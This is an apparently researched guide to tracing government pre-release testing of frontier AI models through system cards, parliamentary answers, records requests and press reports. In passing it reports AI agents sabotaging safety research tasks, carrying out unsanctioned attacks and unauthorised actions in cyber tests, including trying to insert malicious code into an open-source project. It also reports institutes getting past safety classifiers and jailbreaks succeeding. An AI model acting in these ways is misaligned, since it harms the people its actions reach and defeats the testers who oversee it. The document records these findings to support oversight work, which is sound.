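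Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testing at some length but gives very little information about who did it. It calls the testers "specialist independent groups" and then, for each kind of risk, "third party evaluator(s)", which leaves unclear even whether there was one or several. The testers ran scenarios on chemical and biological weapons, tested radiological and nuclear risks, compared the model with humans on cyber tasks, and sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They also looked for deception and for an ability to sabotage AI research.

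The subject of a test doesn't identify the tester. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private organisation, both run sabotage tests, and both tested GPT-6 Astra for sabotage. UK AISI might be behind the sabotage results for Gemini 3 Pro, but a guess like this should stay out of the status column.

A question in the British Parliament is a better lead than Google's report. In January 2026 a member asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from four other companies, "following Google DeepMind's provision of pre-deployment access" to Gemini 3. The minister declined to give a "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question presupposes that the British had access, so whoever drafted it had presumably seen a public statement. That statement is worth finding, because the question can't replace it as evidence and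 Google's report on its own supports only "no statement".

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has less still. xAI gave "third-party evaluators" an early snapshot of the model. They tested its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception and scheming. The card doesn't name any of them, doesn't mention a government, and doesn't include any of their results. The figures it does contain come from xAI's own evaluations, which it ran on the released version unless it noted otherwise.

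The card is dated 7 April 2026 but describes Grok 4.20 as already available on xAI's website and mobile apps, so the release date for the row has to come from another source.

| Wording about outside testers | Example | UK status from this wording alone | US status from this wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute named, results given | GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | No statement |
| "Government organizations" | Mythos Preview | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
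| "External testers", details in later sections | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Open until the whole card has been searched | The same |
| "Third party evaluator(s)", results given | Gemini 3 Pro | No statement | No statement |
| "Third-party evaluators", no results | Grok 4.20 | No statement | No statement |

Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 have the same status as a model whose developer never mentioned outside testing. Their developers mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. Those testers could have included a government institute, but they could also all have been private companies, so neither model has the reported government contact that "ambiguous" requires.

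### What the law makes developers disclose

Developers can be this vague because the two main sets of disclosure rules allow it. Anthropic lists both among the rules its compliance framework covers, and the framework also covers the company's use of external evaluators.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

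The act requires the developer to disclose the extent of outside involvement, but not to name the evaluators or say whether any of them worked for a government. A statement like xAI's, that third parties had an early snapshot for certain tests, might well be enough to comply.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets more requirements for outside evaluation than SB 53 does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators and an explanation of how they chose those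 evaluators.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, most of what developers report about a model goes to the AI Office and not to the public. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The code doesn't require companies to have a government institute test their models, or to publicly name any institute that does. The AI Office may therefore know who tested a model when readers of its system card do not.

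A large developer's card from 2026 should therefore mention outside evaluators, and a card that doesn't is worth querying. It is normal for a card to mention outside evaluators but no government. Such a card is poor evidence either that no government tested the model or that the developer is hiding a test.

### What a card leaves open

A card that names an institute and gives results may still leave several fields in the record blank. The GPT-6 Astra card doesn't state when UK AISI got access, how many days it had, or which snapshot it tested. The same card gives these details for Apollo Research, which tested a "near-final, representative version" over three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them, so they aren't too sensitive to publish. The card does say that UK AISI did its monitorability work in "a limited amount of testing time" and could not complete the part that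 would have tested Astra as an agent. That belongs in the notes, but the "days of access" field should still read "not stated".

A general rule at the front of a system card doesn't necessarily establish which snapshot an outside evaluator tested. Anthropic writes that the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". One page later, it says that its external evaluators test different iterations, some with the model's harmlessness training and some without. Readers can therefore identify the snapshot used in an outside test only if the section on that test specifies it.

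Governments may also test a version that customers cannot get. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that were not commercially available, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. By then GPT-5.6 had been on general release for almost three weeks, so the use of a commercially unavailable configuration doesn't show that a test took place before release.

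A harder problem is that the developer decides what goes into the card and how prominently. Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open and checkable the documents were. It did not test the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results, because these depended on internal test systems, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Similar practices were common at the other companies, and Anthropic did better than they did at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing when a model had seen test material in training.

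The comparison also covered UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed, because the company put the result "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card's summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of the earlier Opus 4.8 (Anthropic). Both can be true, since an overall assessment covers many behaviours and a sevenfold rise from a very low rate may still leave a low rate. But the summary alone gives a different impression of the model than the institute's result does. The record should take its findings from the section on the government's tests, with the underlying counts if the developer gives them.

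Simula found comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documents and thought the pattern was industry-wide. Its sample was small, and it wasn't checking specifically for government testers. Its findings are good evidence that important results can be buried in system cards, but they don't show how often developers leave out a government test altogether.

The GPT-6 Astra card also has a gap, because its section on UK AISI's supply-chain test gives results for Astra but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the card's first page, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based on the company's own evaluations. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than both Sol and GPT-5.5. This doesn't refute OpenAI's evaluations, which used other tests, but it is the comparison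 a reader of that first page would most want to see. The card doesn't show whether UK AISI had yet to finish the runs on the older models by 3 September, or had finished them and the results were left out.

The same uncertainty applies to whole areas of testing. The card has no UK AISI results on Astra's hacking ability. On 1 December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported such a test, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The abstract doesn't give the date of access for either model. According to the card, UK AISI "intends to use" a form of monitoring during its cyber evaluations, which suggests that at least some of them had not yet happened when OpenAI wrote the card. The "tested for" field for GPT-6 Astra should therefore list alignment and monitorability before release, and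 leave out cyber capabilities until UK AISI gives a date.

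## Using government publications, parliamentary answers and records requests

System cards give the developer's account of a government test. Governments' own accounts are scattered across technical reports, short web posts, ministers' answers and, since the summer of 2026, documents from a lawsuit. The US government has published less since 2024, when its institute was releasing full reports on named models.

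### The two joint reports of 2024

The best official evidence of pre-deployment testing is two reports that the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, wrote together in late 2024. One covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other covers OpenAI's o1. Both describe the tests and call the work a "pre-deployment evaluation".

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, according to both the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) and the summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the institutes tested the model before deployment, so both governments get the status "tested before release" with a grade of A. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release, so the publication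 date could wrongly suggest that they tested the model after release, as it could for Mythos Preview.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, so even in "joint" testing, one institute may have tested something that the other did not, or tested it differently. The "tested for" field should have one entry per government, drawn from each institute's own chapters.

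OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The second technical report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms from the developer's side that the evaluations took place but leaves out the results, which the institutes supply.

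Both OpenAI and the institutes describe the tested model as "a version of" o1. That doesn't establish whether it was an early snapshot or the version OpenAI released, so the snapshot field should read "not stated".

| Field | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Status, both governments | Tested before release | Tested before release |
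| Source grade, both governments | A | A |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Days of access | Not stated | Not stated |

The only evidence of timing in these documents is the word "pre-deployment" and the release date, which aren't enough to work out how long the institutes had the models. If the US institute got them only after the American agreements of 29 August 2024, it had at most 54 days with Sonnet and 98 with o1 before release. The real figures were probably much lower, because developers tend to hand over a model late in its development.

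### The September 2025 statement

On 25 September 2025 NIST published a much shorter statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST said that CAISI had worked with the two companies to find security problems in "their advanced AI systems" and had done its evaluations in partnership with UK AISI. NIST did not name the systems or say whether customers could already use them. It referred readers to the companies' blog posts.

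A law firm's summary of those posts, Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, gives the names:

- **Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.** Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against harmful use. They got past them with methods that included disguised text and automated attacks, and Anthropic changed the design.
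- **ChatGPT Agent.** CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.
- **GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.** UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. It had versions of the models without the usual refusals and could see a safety monitor's reasoning. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

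Separating testing before release from testing after it is harder. Whittaker mentions "comprehensive pre-deployment access", but only in general terms, without tying it to a particular system. Some of the testing presumably came before a release, but work on a series of safeguards can easily run across several release dates. Tests of the filters on Opus 4, for example, could have come after that model's release but before Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's quick fix sounds like a repair to a live product, although a company about to launch might move just as fast.

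On this evidence, all four systems are "ambiguous" for whichever institute tested them. The launch-day system cards and the companies' posts are the obvious places to look for dates.

Whittaker says the companies reported their work on 6 October 2025, but NIST had linked to their posts eleven days earlier, so his dates can't settle the question. A secondary summary like this is useful for finding names, but every date in it needs checking.

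### Results without model names

UK AISI published test results early on without naming the models. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced results from tests that the institute ran in April on publicly available models. The tests covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. The institute found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked.

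These results wouldn't settle the status of any row, even if the institute named the models. The models were already public in April, so this testing took place after release. The results also don't justify the status "access only after release", because the institute could have had access to the same model before release and tested it again.

More relevantly, the same progress report says that the institute had also tested one frontier model before its deployment, as the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. A researcher could shortlist candidates from the release calendar, but could only guess which one was tested. The statement belongs in the notes for the whole period, as evidence that at least one British test before release took place by early 2024.

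In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that it had reported results for four language models and carried out "several pre-deployment tests", but it did not name any of the models. A chart of capability growth in its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* can help fill in a row only if the chart identifies the model and dates the test.

### More than 40 evaluations, and how many have names

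In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the closest thing to an official US total. Comparing that figure with the models named publicly gives a rough idea of how much is missing from the public record.

By the date of that statement, public sources had named at least seven models that had undergone an American evaluation. At least one was from DeepSeek, and Axios mentions CAISI's evaluation of it.

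| Model | Who named it | Tested by the US institute before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US institute and Anthropic | Yes |
| o1 | US institute and OpenAI | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Ambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Ambiguous |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Ambiguous |
| DeepSeek (at least one model) | US institute | No, after release |

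Seven named models is a minimum, since CAISI or a developer may have named others elsewhere. If each evaluation covered one model, more than 30 evaluations were of models that haven't been publicly named. But NIST may have counted each area tested as a separate evaluation. The Sonnet report covers four areas and the o1 report three, so those two models could account for seven evaluations. At four evaluations per model, the seven named models would account for 28, and the remaining dozen could cover three more models. The number of unnamed models could be from a handful to more than 30.

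Seven divided by 40 isn't a disclosure rate, because the 40 are evaluations, not models. Some of those evaluations were of models that were still unreleased, which Claims Journal, carrying Bloomberg's story on the announcement, describes as state-of-the-art. Those models have no row because they have no release date, and it would be unreasonable to expect CAISI to announce a company's next product.

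Government pages need archiving as much as system cards do. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department in May 2026 removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. The agreements had been announced that same month, so a researcher who waited a few weeks to save the page could have missed it.

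### The British refusal to give a "running commentary"

The parliamentary question that presupposed British access to Gemini 3 was about the most recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In his answer of 14 January 2026, available on Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to comment on models being tested or on which models the government had access to, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

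The refusal covers access as well as testing, so asking whether the government had access to a model, rather than whether it tested it, won't produce an answer either. It also covers models that were already on the market, although the usual reason for secrecy, protecting an unannounced product, no longer applies to them. Another possible reason is that a list of tested models would also show which companies had not cooperated, and a government that relies on voluntary access has an incentive not to embarrass those companies.

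Narayan's answer doesn't change the status of any model. He gave one reply for all four companies, so it contains no information specific to any of them. He didn't dispute the premise about Gemini 3, but ministers often don't address the premise of a question, so this doesn't confirm it.

The British policy is less strict in practice than it sounds. UK AISI confirmed its early testing of GPT-6 Astra when it published its findings, which fits the second half of Narayan's answer. Britain seems to confirm tests when it publishes the results, so UK AISI's publications are a better place to look for confirmation than parliamentary answers.

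### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary, administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the June executive order.

Three weeks later a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd wrote about "reports" of the instruction, and a footnote in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the Journal's article. The letter therefore doesn't independently confirm the Journal's story, and counting it as a second source would count the same anonymous officials twice.

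There is better evidence that the publications stopped. An Associated Press (AP) story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, states this without attributing it to anyone, and adds that in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. If the instruction was only a pause until the new framework was ready, it should have ended in August, but it had apparently lasted at least three months longer.

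The lack of a CAISI report on a model released since June 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that CAISI did not test it. American entries will also rarely be graded above B without CAISI's confirmation.

The centre also has a new name, which the Associated Press gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A text search for "AISI" won't find "CAISSI", which has a second S, so the new abbreviation needs its own search.

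### The unpublished framework

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for voluntary reviews, which might have shown which agencies test models and what they may disclose. On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it that day. Semafor found that people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

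The executive order doesn't require the secrecy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the order classifies the process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities but leaves the government free to publish the framework or keep it secret. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

According to leaked details reported by Axios, the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews. If the government follows this plan, it will have a dated record of access to every model it reviews. That record would settle most entries in the American column, but the government would almost certainly resist releasing it.

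### What the Protect Democracy lawsuit produced

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also covers the companies involved and the legal authority behind the framework, along with the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

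According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the group sent its request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the bureau did not respond in time to the request for faster handling. OSTP asked the group to send the request another way, so it delivered the request again on 25 August. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

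By mid-September the group had received 132 almost entirely blank pages from OSTP. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the involvement of two officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein. Marcus is a critic of the secrecy, but he linked to the pages so that readers could check. His description doesn't identify a tested model or support a change to any row.

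Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including documents that identify the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. On 30 October ONCD told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

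Oddly, this refusal is more informative than the 132 pages. It came with a Vaughn index, a list of withheld documents with the reasons for withholding each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
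| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The most relevant records are the 28 messages identifying partners that the government had cleared for access to a "covered model" before its release. The government was therefore approving early users from late June, more than a month before it finished the framework. According to Bot Mutiny's description, the index doesn't name the models, and the earliest message could refer to at least two. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also available only to approved organisations around then. The messages are also about who could use a model, and an agency can approve customers without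 testing the model.

The government now argues that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security", but in August the official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, or only part of it may be sensitive. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

The lawsuit is also weak evidence about whether a request for a list of tested models would succeed. Protect Democracy asked for the rules, not the names of the models the government had tested, and its complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It also did not send its request to NIST, CAISI's parent body.

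### Framing a question that officials can answer

The January question in Parliament was broad. It covered four companies and an open-ended set of models, and invited one refusal for everything. A better question would build on something the government has already published. Mythos Preview is a good subject, because UK AISI's findings are public and only the date of access is missing. A member could ask the science secretary:

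> On what date did the AI Security Institute first have access to Claude Mythos Preview, on which it has published findings?

An answer giving a date before 7 April 2026 would change the British entry from "ambiguous" to "tested before release". The minister could still refuse, but would find it harder to argue that the date is sensitive when the results aren't.

Another option is to ask for a number without any names:

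> How many AI models has the AI Security Institute tested before their public release in each year since 2023?

The American total makes this request look reasonable. Asking for models is important because a count of evaluations would have the same problem as CAISI's 40. Questions about general practice can also get answers, as the minister's October 2025 statement on the timing of UK AISI's tests shows. A member might ask what the institute considers when deciding whether to publish a result, or whether its agreements let developers disclose a test.

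Each question should stick to one point, so that a refusal on one doesn't leave the others unanswered. It should also avoid assuming unconfirmed facts, because other people may later quote the question as evidence. Only members can ask these questions, but anyone can make a request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The act has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, much the same grounds that Narayan gave, so it makes sense to keep requests narrow too.

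In the United States, NIST is the natural place to send a request about CAISI's tests. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) he argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the policy, NIST among them, have no executive privilege, and that final agency decisions are public records. The government's October letter shows that it doesn't accept this for the framework. A plain list of completed tests is probably a better candidate, since it contains no legal advice or policy discussion, though the government could still call it confidential business information. The request might read:

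> I request records sufficient to show the name and the evaluation start and end dates of each AI model that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated before 5 May 2026 and that its developer has since released.

The wording "sufficient to show" lets NIST satisfy the request with one spreadsheet instead of searching every email. The cutoff matches the date of the "more than 40" announcement, when someone at NIST presumably had a list to count from. Limiting the request to released models removes the objection about companies' future products. The request also leaves out test results, which are the most sensitive part.

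Some further steps come from Protect Democracy's request and its experience with the agencies:

1. Ask for any part of a document that NIST can separate from the exempt material. A table with the findings blacked out would still show names and dates.
2. Ask for an index of whatever it withholds. Even a complete refusal may then reveal how many records exist and when officials wrote them.
3. Ask which files it searched and with which terms. "No records found" means little if nobody looked in CAISI's files.
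4. Confirm that the request has arrived by a route the agency accepts. Protect Democracy lost 18 days at OSTP over this.
5. Apply for faster handling and a fee waiver only with reasons attached. Faster handling requires a "compelling need", which for groups that mainly inform the public means showing that the matter is urgent.

A fallback is to send a separate request about GPT-5.5 alone, because its American entry still lacks official confirmation. OpenAI has already disclosed the test, which weakens any claim that its existence is a business secret.

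Records requests are likely to be slow. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. At that pace, a request sent to NIST in early December 2026 would be answered in late May 2027. The row should keep its present status until the agency answers, with the date of the request in the notes. A refusal should also be recorded in the notes, but it should change the status only if the agency confirms or denies the test when refusing.

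## Weighing press reports and company statements

System cards and institute publications mostly record tests that happened. Nobody has much reason to announce that a test didn't happen, so evidence of a missing test usually comes from the press, often from unnamed sources and after several retellings. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. The story got a lot of coverage, some of it wrong.

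### How the story came out

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 1 September. Fable 5.1 was for general use, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, was for approved users only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the launch post that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

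By the morning of 9 September, the Financial Times had reported that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT's reporters, Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia, also wrote that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared that US developers were turning protectionist. The Next Web said it had not itself verified the report.

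The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A spokesperson also told the trade site ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, was more direct, acknowledging in September that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's latest model, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). He added that it had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

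On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a senior official told Politico "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, identifies Politico's sources as that official and one other person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to either outlet.

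| Statement | Who made it | On the record? | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some US organisations can use Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Anthropic | Yes | Who could use the model at launch, but not who tested it before then |
| UK AISI had no access before release (by 9 September) | Financial Times | No | The British status, at grade C |
| Comparable US organisations did have access (by 9 September) | Financial Times | No | That some American body had the model, but not which one or what it did |
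| UK AISI still works closely with Anthropic (by 9 September) | Cabinet Office | Yes | Nothing about this model |
| UK AISI did not receive the model (September) | Henry de Zoete | Yes | The British status, at grade B |
| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models (24 and 25 September) | Two people to Politico, one British official to Bloomberg | No | That the request existed by 24 September |

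### The entry for Mythos 5.1

The British status is "access not given". The evidence for this was graded C on 9 September, and de Zoete's acknowledgment raises it to a B. An A would also require confirmation from Anthropic, which the launch post doesn't quite provide, because a model that is off limits to foreign customers can still go to a foreign tester. eWeek points out that UK AISI tested Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, even though it was also restricted to selected US organisations.

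A company's statement about its own product is usually reliable on the point it addresses, but that point may differ slightly from the one the reader cares about. Anthropic was describing who could use Mythos 5.1, and the Cabinet Office was describing a relationship. Neither denied the Financial Times report, but that is poor evidence that the report is true, especially since the government refuses as a matter of policy to discuss which models it has.

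Koopman writes that Anthropic "did not provide" the model, while eWeek writes that the company "declined" to let the institute test it. "Declined" implies that UK AISI asked and Anthropic refused, but nobody has said publicly that the institute asked. The record can use the status "access not given", which is accurate whether or not it did.

The American status should be recorded as "ambiguous", with a grade of C. The "comparable" organisations may well include CAISI, but the summaries of the Financial Times story don't name any of them. According to Anthropic, METR, a private American research organisation, had the model for ten business days before release. A reporter could reasonably call METR comparable to UK AISI, since both test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Even if CAISI had access, that wouldn't show that it ran any tests.

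Jones also writes that the model went only to "US vetting organisations". The word in Anthropic's system card is "vetted", meaning that the organisations are customers the company has checked. Jones's wording could lead a reader to conclude that only evaluators had access.

### The claim that this was a first

Several articles described the exclusion as unprecedented, in slightly different terms. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Jones called it the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the institute had been left out of testing Anthropic's models for the first time.

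Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without letting the institute test it first. If that report is right, all three versions are wrong. Google also reportedly gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025.

Mythos 5.1 might still be the first major Anthropic model that UK AISI missed after it began testing the company's models regularly. Confirming this narrower claim would require a firm status for every major Anthropic release since late 2024, but the entries for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are still "ambiguous". A source inside the British government may know what happened with one model and still be wrong about whether it had happened before. The error about precedent is therefore no reason to doubt the Financial Times's reporting on access, which de Zoete confirmed.

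### Which models the White House request covered

The accounts of Politico's story disagree about which models it concerned. Koopman and Stan connect the request with Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Kelly says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If Kelly's account were right, three more British entries would change to "access not given".

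The evidence favours Koopman and Stan. Stan attributes the Mythos 5.1 example to Politico, which reported that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed to the request so far. Reuters mentions only "new models". None of these three accounts connects the request with the launches of 22 September. Kelly describes those launches and then writes that the White House asked the companies not to share "these", so Kelly seems to have linked two pieces of news from the same week. Kelly's article shows other signs of haste. It names three models but later refers to "both models". The headline says the companies may be withholding models, but the first sentence states UK AISI's loss of access as fact.

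The timing also fits poorly with Kelly's reading. The three models had been out for two days when Politico published, so by then a request to keep them from the British could affect only special versions, such as ones with the safeguards removed.

So the request applied to new models in general, and Mythos 5.1 was the one known example. The request could still have affected Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna before 22 September, but no known source with direct knowledge has said that it did. On this evidence, the British status of these three models is "no statement", with the request recorded in the notes. Any change to those entries should quote Politico's own article, because the summaries conflict.

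### Whether the request explains the exclusion

The two stories don't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House told it to. Butcher (2026) combines them in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writing in October that the White House had "ordered" companies the month before to stop sharing their latest models, "prompting" Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote "asked", not "ordered", and the timing contradicts Butcher's account. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so any British testing before release would have taken place in August or earlier, before the reported order.

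The White House could have made the request before Politico's story of 24 September, since none of the accounts dates the request and the senior official described it as an existing policy. An earlier request would also fit with the administration's actions over the summer. Axios reported that in June the same office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was dictating by July which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

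The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites. This also looks more like a general restriction on foreign bodies than a dispute between Anthropic and UK AISI.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had paused UK AISI's cyber testing. A few weeks before the release, the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. eWeek reports that Anthropic acknowledged the episode in August and paused some external cyber evaluations. If those included UK AISI's, the pause alone might have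 prevented the institute's cyber tests of Mythos 5.1. However, the pause can't have covered all external cyber testing, because private firms attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for Anthropic before its release.

The White House request is the most likely explanation, but Anthropic has not publicly given a reason. The reason doesn't affect the status, but the notes should read "reason not established" and list the request as a possible cause.

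### Whether UK AISI had Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the institute could in principle have tested the model through Fable 5.1 without getting access to Mythos 5.1. None of the reports on the affair addresses this. In Koopman's paraphrase, De Zoete's acknowledgment concerned Anthropic's "latest model", which could mean Mythos 5.1 alone or the weights behind both products.

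Anthropic's system card doesn't mention UK AISI in its sections on external testing of AI research and of cyber safeguards. The testers named there are METR and three private firms (Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan). This is weak evidence that UK AISI didn't test Fable 5.1 before release, because its results can also appear under alignment or biology. The Cabinet Office's reply to the Financial Times story is also weak evidence, because it mentioned a model from OpenAI, and prerelease testing of Fable 5.1 would have been a better answer.

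These clues suggest that UK AISI did not have Fable 5.1 early, but they aren't enough to conclude "access not given". A government that had Mythos 5.1 had the underlying model, so that finding also applies to other products on the same weights. But a government without Mythos 5.1 might still have had Fable 5.1, so lack of access to one product doesn't establish lack of access to another.

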